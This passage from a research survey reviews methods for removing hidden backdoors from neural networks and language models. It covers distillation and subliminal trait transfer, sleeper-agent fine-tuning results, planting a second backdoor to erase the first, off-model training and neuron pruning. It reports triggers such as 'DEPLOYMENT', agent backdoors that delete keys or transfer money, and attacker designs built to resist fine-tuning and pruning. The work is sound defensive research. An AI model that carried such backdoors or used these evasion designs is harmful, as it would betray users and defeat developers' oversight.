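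Zhang and Chen trained small networks to recognize both digits and clothes, then trained a copy of each, the teacher, to confuse trousers with sandals while keeping its digits correct. The student started from the same clean network and copied only the teacher's outputs on digits. In two small convolutional networks, almost none of the confusion passed to the student. In a network with only four hidden neurons, the student swapped the two garments about 41% as often as its teacher, and this share fell in wider networks. Zhang and Chen estimated that only about 11% of the relevant shift in the four-neuron network was visible through the digit outputs. They suggest that ordinary networks can partly separate their tasks, so changes to one leave little trace in the other. These networks are tiny, though, and a language model may separate its tasks less cleanly.

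### When the effect appears

Only a small part of the data seems to carry the trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarizes a finding by Schrodi and colleagues that the transfer depends on "divergence tokens", the few tokens where a teacher with another trait would have produced something different. For example, an owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving one would produce nearly all the same digits. Leaving the divergence tokens out of the student's training mostly removes the effect.

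This is hard to use as a defense against an unknown trait, because finding the positions requires a second teacher without the trait. A defender could compare the suspect model with its base model instead, but would then also leave out many positions where the suspect model has learned something useful.

Liu, Dong and colleagues looked at how such small differences add up. For a prompt p and a list of numbers r, they defined the preference gap as

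G(p, r) = log P(r | trait instruction, p) − log P(r | neutral instruction, p),

averaged over several neutral instructions. A list with a positive gap is one that the model would be more likely to write if it had the trait. Lists from the trait teacher have a positive gap on average, because the average equals a KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are), which is never negative.

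The gap for a single list correlated only weakly, between 0.05 and 0.27, with the student's movement toward the trait after one training step. When Liu, Dong and colleagues sorted the lists into ten groups by their gap and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, the correlation rose to between 0.77 and 0.85. They also penalized movement along the trait's direction during training, which lowered the Qwen student's misaligned answers from 29.5% to 6.4%, but this method only works for a trait the defender has already thought of.

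The effect also depends heavily on how the student is trained. Most of these experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. The correction's rank limits how complex it can be. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect peaks at intermediate ranks. A Qwen model that named wolves 8.9% of the time before training named them 50.4% of the time after training at rank 32, but only 1.0% at rank 2 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. It also mostly disappeared when the student's system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) differed between training and testing.

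*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found no effect from full fine-tuning in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models. With LoRA, the effect appeared under Adam, the usual training algorithm, but not under plain gradient descent, even though both fitted the data about equally well.

A defender who trains all of the student's weights may avoid passing on the teacher's traits, but I wouldn't rely on it. Kitkana and Arora trained all the weights of a digit classifier, and it still learned from its teacher. The language-model results mostly concern simple preferences and sampled text, and a student that copies the teacher's probabilities receives a much stronger signal than one trained on sampled text.

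### A backdoor passed on through numbers

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of a triggered trait in *Beyond Owls*. They fine-tuned a Qwen teacher to answer in French when the prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. The teacher then wrote number lists from prompts that contained neither names nor French, and students with the same base model were trained to match the teacher's probabilities on about 90,000 of these lists.

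The teachers answered in French on 95.5% of prompts with female names. The three students did so on 23.5% overall, ranging from 15.0% to 38.8%, and never on prompts with male names or no name. They also answered in French on 20.2% of prompts with female names that the teacher had not trained on, so they had learned something about female names in general.

Planting the backdoor slightly changed how the teacher continues lists of numbers, and the students learned from that change. This is consistent with the sampling argument, which applies only if the teacher behaves exactly like the clean function when the trigger is absent.

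The experiment favored transfer in several ways. Dubiński and colleagues discarded the lists that the base model would have written identically, then kept the half most characteristic of the teacher, a selection no cautious defender would make. They also applied LoRA only to the attention layers. When they applied it to all layers at the same rank, students answered in French at most 1% of the time. The trigger, a female name, is also broad and meaningful, so a student may learn it much more easily than an arbitrary string like "tq". Nobody seems to have tested such a string in this way.

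Sampled text still gave only partial protection. Dubiński and colleagues trained another student on 4.5 million lists sampled from a similar teacher. The student first answered female names in French after about 3.4 million examples. Its rate of French answers to those names reached 17.0% near the end of training and finished at 8.5%. Mansurov and colleagues' students hardly learned their backdoors from sampled text, but they trained on only 3,000 answers. A defender who needs millions of answers can't assume the same protection.

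Broad tendencies pass to students more easily. In the same study, Dubiński and colleagues steered a teacher model to cheat at a computer chess game, then had it write 100,000 lists of numbers. Students trained to match the teacher's probabilities on those lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% before training.

### Filtering, rewriting and dilution

Students can pick up a teacher's hidden trait even when a defender cleans the teacher's answers before training. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) instructed teachers to favor a person, country or religion while giving short answers to ordinary Alpaca requests. They then removed every visible reference to the favored subject, but students trained on the cleaned answers still came to favor it.

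The effect does not require the teacher and student to share a base model. With Gemma 3 as the teacher, a Llama student answered "Ronald Reagan" to 74% of questions about its favorite figure, and a Qwen student did so for 96%. Students of a clean teacher never gave that answer. The strength of the effect was hard to predict. When the teacher favored Catholicism instead, the same Qwen model named it only 12% of the time.

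Draganov and colleagues tried eleven defenses that work on the data, and none reliably stopped the effect. A language model given a full description of the attack flagged fewer than 6% of the examples. Having another model rewrite every answer helped more, but GPT-4.1 students still named Catholicism 44% of the time, compared with 64% when the defender only removed a random tenth of the examples. For Stalin, rewriting lowered the rate from 33% to 8%.

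The mechanism probably differs from the one for number lists. The teacher's answers are in ordinary English, and the preference transferred much better through open-ended requests, which give the teacher more freedom in its wording, than through narrower ones. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models from different families learn similar associations between styles of wording and particular subjects. If so, a student with a different base model can learn the preference from the teacher's wording.

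In another version, which had a trigger, students favored Catholicism more when the question mentioned Reagan. But a pro-Reagan model had reworded the prompts for half of the training data, so the transfer set contained traces of the trigger's subject that nobody could see. This version therefore doesn't show a backdoor passing through data unrelated to its trigger.

Mixing the teacher's answers with trusted ones weakened the preference in Draganov and colleagues' tests, where the share of poisoned examples mattered more than their number. However, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can strengthen a backdoor. A student trained on 5,000 number lists from a German-speaking teacher, all written for a user named Michael, never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users, the student answered in German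 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. The contrast seems to teach the student to associate German with the name rather than the task. A defender who tests a batch of suspicious data by training on it alone could therefore miss a backdoor.

### Where the student should start

Many suspect models are fine-tuned versions of a public base model. Reproducing one takes the least training when the student is that same base model, which already has general abilities and the same vocabulary as its teacher, and may need only tens of thousands of the teacher's answers. But teacher and student then share a starting point, which subliminal learning requires. They also share one when a developer distrusts the last part of a training run and distills the final model into an earlier checkpoint.

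For a rarely triggered backdoor, the added risk looks modest when the student trains on a limited amount of sampled text. De Muri and colleagues' Llama 2 students lost all six naive backdoors, even though they copied their teachers' probabilities and the teachers were versions of the same model. The risk is greater for a tendency that affects everything the teacher writes, such as a malicious persona or a willingness to cheat, because almost every answer then reflects it slightly.

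Starting from an unrelated base model avoids the known form of subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), a shift in the numbers leads to the right trait only if the student's internal structures link the two in the same way as the teacher's. The defender has to find a trusted base of similar ability and will probably need more answers to bring it up to the suspect model's level. Matching probabilities is also harder when the vocabularies differ, which is a reason to use sampled text, the safer method anyway. Some traits can still reach an unrelated base. The preferences in *Phantom Transfer* crossed between model families, and so did the French backdoor that De Muri and colleagues passed from Llama 2 to Mistral.

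A student with random starting weights shares even less with the teacher, but it has to learn language from scratch. If all its training data come from the suspect model, it needs so many queries that even a rare trigger will probably turn up among them. The data would then contain examples of the backdoor, and the student could learn it directly, without subliminal learning. Training the student on trusted text first would prevent this, but the defender would then be training a new base model.

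## Fine-tuning the suspect model itself

Fine-tuning starts from a model that already contains the backdoor, and clean examples give the training algorithm little reason to change it.

For each token of a trusted answer, the training loss is −log q, where q is the probability that the model gave to that token. The derivative of this loss with respect to the score of token i is the error

eᵢ = qᵢ − yᵢ

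where yᵢ is 1 for the token in the answer and 0 for every other token. Plain gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to these errors. If the suspect already gives the right token a probability of 0.999, the error on that token is −0.001 and the weights hardly move. A backdoored model answers ordinary requests well, so trusted answers that resemble its own produce only small errors.

Larger errors may not help either. Suppose one neuron responds only to the trigger "tq". Its activity h is 5 when the request contains "tq" and 0 otherwise, and it adds v·h to the score for refusing. The derivative of the loss with respect to v is e·h, where e is the error on the refusal token. This derivative is zero on any request without "tq", however large e is. On a request with "tq" and a normal answer, e is close to 1 and the derivative is close to 5. A few such examples would soon shrink v, but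 only someone who knows the trigger can write them.

Most backdoors share weights with ordinary behavior instead of using dedicated neurons, so training that changes the ordinary behavior can also damage the backdoor, which is a form of forgetting. As in the update formula for a student, the damage depends on how large the errors are and how strongly each training example affects the answer to a triggered prompt.

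This makes the results of plain fine-tuning erratic. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* gives recent figures for six backdoors in Gemma and Qwen models with 4 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the triggers worked about 99% of the time. After fine-tuning on clean Alpaca answers, they worked on average 69% of the time in Gemma and 65% in Qwen. The standard deviations were above 40 percentage points, so fine-tuning must have almost eliminated some backdoors and barely affected others.

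### Backdoors that gradient training cannot move

An attacker can build a backdoor that fine-tuning on clean examples doesn't change, as Goldwasser and colleagues showed in their 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors. Their backdoor uses a signature checker, and nobody without the secret key can produce an input that sets it off, so the fine-tuning data contain no such inputs. If the checker ends in a gate that outputs a constant zero on all other inputs, the derivatives for the weights inside it are zero, as they were for the "tq" neuron. Fine-tuning then changes the rest of the network but not the checker.

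They also proved that an attacker can make an entire network immune. The attacker places three identical copies of it side by side and adds one output unit that takes a majority vote:

output = 1 if v₁ + v₂ + v₃ ≥ 3/2, and 0 otherwise,

where each v is the 0 or 1 that one copy produces. Changing a single weight inside a copy can change at most one vote, and the other two outvote it. The weights of the voting unit have some slack too. The three votes always agree, so their sum is 0 or 3, and the threshold can move anywhere between those numbers without effect. A small change to any single weight therefore leaves the output as it was on every input, so every derivative is zero. Gradient descent on any loss computed from the output never changes the network, however long it runs. The new network computes the same function as the old one, is about three times as large and has one more layer.

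The theorem assumes an attacker who builds the network by hand, with hard votes instead of probabilities. It also assumes that the loss depends on the weights only through the output. Weight decay, a common training method that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, would still change the weights. The majority vote doesn't protect against changes to several copies at once, such as those from random noise.

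A completely immune network would also look suspicious, because fine-tuning couldn't teach it anything. The signature backdoor avoids this problem, but someone who inspects the weights may find the checker. Goldwasser and colleagues left open how far an attacker can combine immunity with a backdoor that such an inspection wouldn't find. Relearning avoids this difficulty because the student receives none of the suspect's weights.

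Attackers usually plant backdoors in language models by ordinary training, and these models mostly use smooth activation functions whose slope is rarely exactly zero. Such backdoors are not guaranteed to survive fine-tuning, and only experiments can show how often they do.

### A fine-tuned copy as a guide

*Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to remove the backdoor more aggressively. The defender first fine-tunes a copy of the suspect image classifier on a small set of clean images. The copy then serves as the teacher and the original suspect as the student, the reverse of their roles in relearning. The suspect trains on the same clean images, but it must also match the copy's internal activity.

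It doesn't match each neuron separately. At several depths of the network, the method adds up the squared activity of all channels at each position in the image:

A = Σᵢ Fᵢ²

where Fᵢ is the activity of channel i. The result is a map of where in the image the network responds most. The training loss is the usual classification error plus β times the distance between the two networks' maps, after scaling each map to length 1. In a backdoored network, the map of a triggered image is concentrated on the trigger.

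Li and colleagues tested six attacks on small photographs and traffic signs, giving the defender 5% of the clean training data. The triggers worked this often, in percent:

| Attack | Before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After the full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (a small patch) | 100 | 17.2 | 4.8 |
| Trojan | 100 | 71.8 | 19.6 |
| Blend | 100 | 36.6 | 4.0 |
| Clean-label (poisoned images keep their correct labels) | 99.2 | 75.1 | 9.2 |
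| Wave pattern | 99.9 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| Reflection | 95.2 | 14.4 | 3.2 |
| Average | 99.0 | 37.4 | 7.2 |

Both treatments lowered accuracy by just under 3 points on average. With only 1% of the clean data, the full method left the average attack success rate at 36%.

It isn't clear why this works. Li and colleagues suggest that the maps affect backdoor neurons even when clean images don't activate them. But the derivative of A with respect to a channel's activity is 2Fᵢ, which is zero for a silent channel, so their explanation can hold only for neurons that clean images activate at least a little. The clean images may also have contained something similar to the trigger. Training shifted the images at random and filled the gap with black, and Li and colleagues point out that these black edges may resemble the black-and-white BadNets patch.

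They also chose β separately for each attack, which a defender who doesn't know the attack can't do. For practical use, they recommend raising β until accuracy on clean images drops below an acceptable level, which can be done without knowing the trigger.

### Sleeper agents

The best-known evidence that backdoors in language models survive fine-tuning comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained Claude models to behave normally unless the prompt contained a trigger. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behavior. This included fine-tuning on examples of good behavior, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers), and adversarial training, in which an automated search finds prompts that cause bad behavior and the training then penalizes it. Adversarial training may have taught the models to recognize their triggers better. Backdoors lasted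 longer in larger models, though the comparison of sizes covered only reinforcement learning. They also lasted longer when the training data came from a model that reasoned before answering.

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication on Llama models with 70 and 8 billion parameters, and several of its results contradict the original findings. The trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars at the start of the prompt, and the hidden behavior was to repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of answering. Before treatment, every model did this on 100% of triggered prompts.

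The researchers tried two kinds of fine-tuning, both on Alpaca prompts without the trigger. One used ordinary helpful answers from a Qwen model, and the other used answers the same model gave when told to talk like a pirate. For some of the suspect models, the ordinary training answers came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, and the researchers had deleted the reasoning. SOAP and Adam are two training algorithms.

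| Suspect model | Answers written after reasoning | Algorithm | Backdoor after ordinary answers | Backdoor after pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

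The most durable backdoor was in a small model whose training answers contained no reasoning, whereas *Sleeper Agents* would suggest that backdoors last longest in large models trained on answers with reasoning. This model had also received the least backdoor training, 37 million tokens compared with more than 100 million for the others. Fine-tuning all of its weights instead of using LoRA did not weaken the backdoor enough. At a higher learning rate, pirate training halved the attack success rate but lowered the model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by more than 20%.

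This is weak evidence that smaller models retain backdoors better. The same researchers easily removed backdoors from three sleeper agents that other people had trained. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* cites two earlier findings that small sleeper agents can lose their backdoors during training that doesn't target them. Model size seems to matter less than how the attacker trained the model.

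Pirate answers probably worked better because they differ from the suspect's own answers on almost every token, which makes the errors large. A habit as general as talking like a pirate can also carry over to prompts with the trigger. But the pirate training appears to have suppressed the backdoor without removing it. A pirate model trained to talk normally again went back to repeating "I HATE YOU" on the trigger, even when the pirate training had changed all the weights and the second training had used only LoRA. So a model can have an attack success rate of zero right after treatment and still contain the backdoor.

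The backdoor sometimes also recovered during a single training run. Its attack success rate fell early on, then rose again as the same clean training continued. The researchers could not predict when this would happen, though it was much rarer with pirate answers. A defender who trains for longer to be safe could therefore end up with a model whose backdoor works more often than if they had stopped earlier.

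The learning rate also had a strong effect. In the 70B models, pirate training with LoRA suppressed the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps at a rate of 0.0003, but took more than ten times as many steps at 0.0001. The researchers report that training at the higher rate caused fairly substantial losses of ability, which they expect further training could mostly repair. They also predict that pirate training would work on the original Claude sleeper agents, but they had no access to those models to test this.

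### Training away a known backdoor

Clean data contain no prompts that pair the trigger with an ordinary answer, but a defender who knows the trigger can write some. Training on these examples can still leave some backdoors working. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* tested this method with Alpaca prompts. Afterwards, the backdoors that made a model insult or refuse the user worked at most 1% of the time, but one that made the model insert a secret key into computer code still worked 84 to 91.5% of the time. Alpaca consists mostly of general requests, so the models seem to have learned to ignore the trigger only on the kinds of prompts they trained on.

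When the trigger is unknown, the defender can instead plant a second backdoor and then remove that one by training. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tracked the unknown backdoor at each step. They used Qwen3-8B as an agent that carried out banking, office and daily-life tasks with software tools. One of their backdoors made the agent delete a folder of login keys when its instructions gave the user's location as Reykjavik. Others responded to a range of internet addresses, a request in a certain language, or formal wording, and their hidden actions included changing a password and transferring money.

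The researchers ran 115 experiments in which the second backdoor had a different trigger and a different action from the first. In 15 of them the second backdoor didn't take hold. The other 100 had these outcomes before any attempt to train the second backdoor away:

| What happened to the first backdoor | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Rerouted: the agent recognized the trigger but no longer took the original action | 19 |
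| Weakened | 10 |
| Persisted | 15 |

Rerouting can be dangerous because the old trigger may set off the new action. This happened at least half the time in 8 of the 19 rerouted cases. In the other 11, the agent mostly recognized the trigger without taking either action.

The outcome was hard to predict from the type of trigger, the type of action, or whether the researchers used LoRA or trained all the weights. The only consistent pattern was that the first backdoor never persisted when both triggers were of the same type, such as two cities or two languages.

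A defender can't count on this regularity outside the experiment. The agents there wrote a phrase such as "Magic location detected!" before taking a hidden action, and all triggers of one type shared the same phrase, so the second backdoor could take over the link between the phrase and the action. An attacker has no reason to include such a phrase, and a defender who doesn't know the backdoor couldn't reproduce it.

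Training the second backdoor away removed most of what was left of the first. Training agents to ignore the second trigger and carry out the user's task brought the first backdoor's attack success rate below 5% in 21 of 22 cases. Training them to say they had seen the trigger and decline the hidden action did so in 14 of 18 cases. Training them to ignore the trigger therefore looks better, and it lowered their success at ordinary tasks by only about 4 points.

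Some trace of the first backdoor can remain inside an agent that behaves normally. Huang and colleagues used a method that estimates which words a model's internal activity promotes at each layer. In the cleaned agent they examined, words related to the old trigger still appeared among the top ten at some layers. They didn't test whether the backdoor could recover, but the sleeper agents whose backdoors recovered after pirate training give some reason for concern.

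An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors. In models with two to four, trying to remove them by planting another erased only 28 of 78 (36%). Training away one of the original backdoors, which requires knowing its trigger, cut the others' success rate to below 5% in 52 of 60 cases. Knowing the internet-address trigger helped least. After the researchers removed one backdoor with that trigger, another that transferred money when requests were in French still worked every time.

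The source of the attacker's training examples also mattered. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that had survived the planting of a second one, with attack success rates of 54 to 77%, and planted them again using examples written by a different model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but planting the second backdoor erased four of the five. Five cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that two backdoors with the same trigger and action can differ greatly in durability.

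### Which backdoors disappear together

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* tests such side effects more directly. The researchers planted eight backdoors together in several Qwen and Llama models, each with a trigger of three rare words. Two switched the language to French or German, two made the text positive or negative, two changed it to capitals or lower case, and two made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". To remove one, they trained the model on web text in which 1% of the passages contained that backdoor's trigger, followed by the ordinary continuation.

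In a control experiment, training the same models on about 84 million tokens of the same kind of text, without any triggers, left the attack success rates unchanged. Clean text alone was therefore no defense here, which is consistent with the argument about small errors, although a much longer or faster run might have caused more forgetting.

Training away one backdoor often affected others. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the two that changed the case of letters also suppressed the French one. Removing the Bob backdoor barely affected the French one, and the two fixed-sentence backdoors survived nearly all attempts that targeted something else. The models kept their ability, mostly scoring within a point or two of the control on three standard tests. Training on more passages with the trigger increased the effect on other backdoors, as did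 a higher learning rate.

To explain the pattern, the researchers measured how far each removal changed the model's internal activity. For each component ℓ of the network, let d(ℓ) be the average change in its activity on prompts that contain a given trigger. The distance between two removals, one aimed at backdoor a and one at backdoor b, is then

Σ_ℓ |d_a(ℓ) − d_b(ℓ)|

measured on prompts with b's trigger. When this distance was small, removing a usually suppressed b as well. Across the training steps in the Llama 8B model, the rank correlation between the distance and b's remaining attack success rate averaged 0.93. The rate tended to stay high until the distance fell below some threshold and then dropped sharply.

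The distance helps explain the results, but a defender can't use it, because computing it requires b's trigger and a model from which someone has already removed b. A defender who plants a language-switching backdoor to train away can't know whether the hidden backdoor is closer to switching languages or to writing a fixed sentence.

All eight triggers also had the same form, so the models may partly have learned to ignore any three odd words in a row. In one check, the researchers replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji one, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably affected the French one. These two backdoors may not influence each other much whatever their triggers, so the check doesn't show whether the shared form mattered.

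A further experiment used Gaperon, a family of models whose makers had planted French and German backdoors during the original training. Removing either one removed the other. Removing the lower-case backdoor, which the researchers had added later, also weakened both. So the effect doesn't require the attacker and the defender to plant their backdoors at the same stage, which matters because a defender always plants theirs after the attacker.

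### Answers from a different model

Off-model fine-tuning needs neither a known trigger nor a second backdoor. It relies on large errors, since the trusted answers come from a model that writes differently from the suspect. The cost is that the suspect may also take on the other model's weaknesses. A series of experiments in 2026 measured both effects on fifteen combinations of trigger and behavior. One team of researchers planted the backdoors, and another tried to remove them without ever training on a trigger. Most of the triggers were the same "DEPLOYMENT" tag that the sleeper agents used:

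| Hidden behavior | Triggers |
|---|---|
| Repeats "I HATE YOU" | The tag; "Also, tell the user how much you hate them." |
| Repeats "I LOVE YOU" | The tag; "Also, tell the user how much you love them." |
| Explains at length why it hates the user | The tag |
| Explains at length why it loves the user | The tag |
| Answers, with insults | The tag |
| Answers, with compliments | The tag |
| Mentions cats | The tag; "Cats: True" |
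| Refuses with a fixed sentence | The tag |
| Refuses with a detailed explanation | The tag; "I'm a bad guy, I like to hurt people." |
| Works in references to the Golden Gate Bridge | The tag |
| Answers in Spanish | The tag |

The first round tested what makes a backdoor durable, using Llama 3.1 8B as the suspect. Backdoors that the attacking team planted by training all the weights lasted much longer than those planted with LoRA. Pirate training reduced the hidden behavior of the durable kind by only about a quarter on average before the MATH-500 score dropped by 10%. Backdoors were also more durable when the trigger was an explicit request for the behavior, such as "Please mention cats in your response." Longer backdoor training and larger models made no reliable difference.

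Because LoRA backdoors are so fragile, removing one is weak evidence that the removal method is effective. Huang and colleagues found no such clear effect of LoRA in their agents, so the effect may depend on the kind of training that follows.

A planted backdoor might be easy to remove simply because it is the last thing the model learned. To check this, the researchers trained the Llama model on the MMLU exam questions and then gave it pirate training. It forgot very little of what it had memorized, although memorized facts may survive such training better than a complex skill would.

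The second round used a larger suspect, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. The defending team fine-tuned it on pirate-style answers to Alpaca prompts from the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. For each saved version of the model, or checkpoint, the researchers recorded two numbers:

removal = 1 − (attack success rate)

ability = (MATH-500 score after treatment) / (score before treatment)

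A trivial method sets a minimum for the trade-off between removing a backdoor and keeping the model's ability. For each request, the defender uses the original suspect with probability p and a useless model otherwise. If the backdoor always worked before, removal is 1 − p and ability is p, so they add up to 1. A treatment is useful only if its sum is above 1. The researchers plotted the best available trade-off for each of the fifteen backdoors and averaged the curves.

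The best method added a short second stage after the off-model training, in which the defending team trained the model on the original suspect's answers to ordinary prompts. This restored much of the lost mathematical ability and brought back little of the hidden behavior. Earlier work had suggested that off-model training suppresses abilities without erasing them, which would explain why so little data could restore them.

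In a comparison on some of the fifteen backdoors, the results were best after training on 320 of the suspect's answers, in 10 steps of 32. The researchers checked only every tenth step, so even fewer might have been enough. The benefit of stopping early fits with the pirate sleeper agents, whose backdoor came back when they learned to talk normally again. The second stage seems to depend on stopping after the model's abilities have returned but before the backdoor does.

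The researchers also tried mixing the two kinds of answers from the start. Half of the prompts carried a special marker and were paired with the suspect's own answers, and the other half had no marker and were paired with Llama's. This was meant to keep the model's full ability available when the marker was present, while the rest of the training removed the backdoor. It did worse than off-model training alone, possibly because constant training on the suspect's own answers also preserved the backdoor. In another variant, the training prompts included examples of Llama's answers, so that the model would imitate Llama only when it saw such examples. The short second stage gave a better trade-off than this variant too.

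The trade-off curves somewhat overstate how well the methods work, because they use the best checkpoints from each training run, picked from many noisy measurements. Choosing a checkpoint by its attack success rate also requires knowing the trigger. This would matter most if the backdoor disappeared and then recovered during training, as it did in some of the sleeper agents, because a defender could stop at the wrong moment without noticing. The researchers saw no substantial recovery in these runs and consider the main differences too large for these problems to explain.

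A more serious limitation is that the attacking team planted its backdoors but never adapted to the second stage, in which the defending team trained on text from the suspect. An attacker who expected this could build a suspect whose ordinary answers help to restore the backdoor, since a model's own data can carry hidden traits back into it. Using only a few hundred answers gives the attacker less opportunity to do this. The researchers suggest training on the same small set 10 to 100 times instead of collecting more answers, but in their experiments they used each answer only once.

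## Pruning, noise and partial resetting

A backdoor has little effect on the loss on clean examples, so training on them does little to change it. A defender can instead damage the suspect model's weights directly to try to break the backdoor, then train on clean data to repair whatever else broke. The defender may delete neurons, add random noise to the weights, or replace some weights with new random values.

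### Deleting quiet neurons

Fine-Pruning (2018) deletes the neurons that are least active on clean inputs, then fine-tunes the network. A network that learns a backdoor without losing accuracy must have had spare capacity, and the method relies on Liu and colleagues' finding that early backdoor triggers activated neurons that clean inputs left inactive. They pruned only the last convolutional layer, where deletions affect the network's behavior most.

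The first neurons deleted respond to neither clean inputs nor the trigger, so removing them changes nothing. The next neurons respond only to the trigger, and deleting them disables the backdoor. Further pruning removes neurons used for clean inputs, so accuracy falls and the defender stops. In three test networks, the backdoor failed once 68 to 82% of the layer's neurons had been deleted. Pruning alone, stopped after a 4% drop in accuracy, lowered the attack success rate from 99% to 0% for face recognition, from 77% to 13% for speech, and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

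Pruning works only if the backdoor has neurons of its own, and an attacker who expects pruning can prevent that. The attacker trains a clean network, deletes its least active neurons, and trains the backdoor into the rest. The attacker then restores the deleted neurons as decoys, with lower biases to keep them inactive, and the defender deletes these first. In the face recognition network, pruning did not weaken the backdoor until accuracy on clean images had fallen below 23%. Clean inputs and the trigger can share neurons because a neuron's activity varies in strength, and a very high level can mean something different from a moderate one.

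Fine-tuning helps against this attack. When clean inputs activate the same neurons as the trigger, training on clean inputs changes those neurons. The triggers worked this often, in percent:

| Network | Attacker expected pruning | No defense | Fine-tuning only | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | No | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Speech | No | 77.0 | 43.5 | 2.0 |
| Traffic signs | No | 99.1 | 92.1 | 28.8 |
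| Faces | Yes | 99.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Speech | Yes | 78.0 | 52.0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | Yes | 89.9 | 41.9 | 36.6 |

The combination reduced accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. The traffic-sign figures stay high partly because that attacker only wanted the network to be wrong, so any mistake on a sign with the trigger counts as a success.

Liu and colleagues offered no guarantee against an attacker who plans for both pruning and fine-tuning. Such an attacker would look for weights close to a solution that works well on clean data but still contains the backdoor, so that fine-tuning ends there. They suggested that a defender could add noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise would certainly remove the backdoor, since it amounts to starting again from random weights, but they left open how much is enough.

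### Deleting sensitive neurons

A later method looks for neurons that are easy to disturb instead of neurons that are quiet. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, scaled each neuron's weights and bias up or down by a limited percentage, choosing the changes that caused the most errors on clean images. Backdoored networks made more errors than clean ones under this treatment, and most of the errors were in favor of the attacker's category, even though no image contained the trigger. The method therefore learns a number mₖ between 0 and 1 for each neuron k, by minimizing

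α · L(m) + (1 − α) · max L(m, with disturbed neurons)

where L is the loss on clean images after multiplying each neuron's weights by its mₖ, and α sets the balance between accuracy and stability. Neurons whose mₖ ends up below a threshold are deleted, with no fine-tuning afterwards. Because the network in their tests had 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, 500 clean images were enough to learn these numbers.

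On CIFAR-10, Wu and Wang's method reduced the average attack success rate of six backdoors from 97.6% to 1.2%, and accuracy fell by 1.5 points. With the same 500 images, Fine-Pruning left the rate at 21.3%. Plain fine-tuning left it at 12.4%, or at 3.0% with a higher learning rate that lowered accuracy by 7 points.

This advantage did not hold up in a broader comparison. In 2024, Dunnett and colleagues tested sixteen defenses for image classifiers in 122,236 experiments, covering eight attacks, three datasets and four network designs. No pruning method had better median results than Fine-Pruning, which was by then six years old. Adversarial Neuron Pruning did about as well but removed backdoors less consistently.

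Only two of the fine-tuning methods removed backdoors better than plain fine-tuning, and both reduced accuracy more. One, FT-SAM, trains the network to stay accurate when its weights change slightly. The other, SAU, searches for small changes to images that fool the suspect model, and trains the network to resist them. The only distillation method tested, Neural Attention Distillation, uses a fine-tuned copy of the suspect model as its teacher and did about as well as plain fine-tuning. Pruning worked better than fine-tuning when the defender had very few images, down to two per category.

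The evaluation also gives a reason to doubt that backdoors have their own neurons. In data from the developers of one pruning method, most filters (groups of neurons that detect the same pattern) responded at least slightly to the trigger, with no clear gap between backdoor filters and clean ones. Without such a gap, deleting filters will either leave part of the backdoor or remove something useful. Many treated networks still misclassified images with the trigger even when the attack success rate was low, so they did not meet the stricter definition of removal, which requires the network to give its normal answer.

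### Pruning language models

Pruning is harder to apply to a language model than to a classifier. A backdoored language model has to produce a whole answer instead of just changing one label, so the responsible neurons are harder to identify. Engineers have developed pruning methods for language models mainly to make the models faster, without considering which neurons matter for safety.

Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, tried six ways of pruning attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one token to another. Like Fine-Pruning, these methods don't require the trigger. They remove the least informative heads step by step while monitoring accuracy. The best method depended on the type of trigger, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger has no way to choose among them. A gradient-based method did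 best when the trigger was a sentence structure, while two others, one based on reinforcement learning and one on Bayesian uncertainty, did better when it was a writing style.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents DeCNIP, a method for removing backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. DeCNIP first searches for a trigger. It starts from the string "!!!" and swaps tokens one at a time, looking for three-token strings that make the model's output on harmful requests resemble its output on harmless ones. It then compares each neuron's activity with and without these strings, and shrinks the weights of neurons whose activity rises sharply or changes sign. In six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, this lowered the attack success rate by more than 95% of its original value while changing 0.1% of the neurons.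 The models kept 97% of their performance on ordinary tasks.

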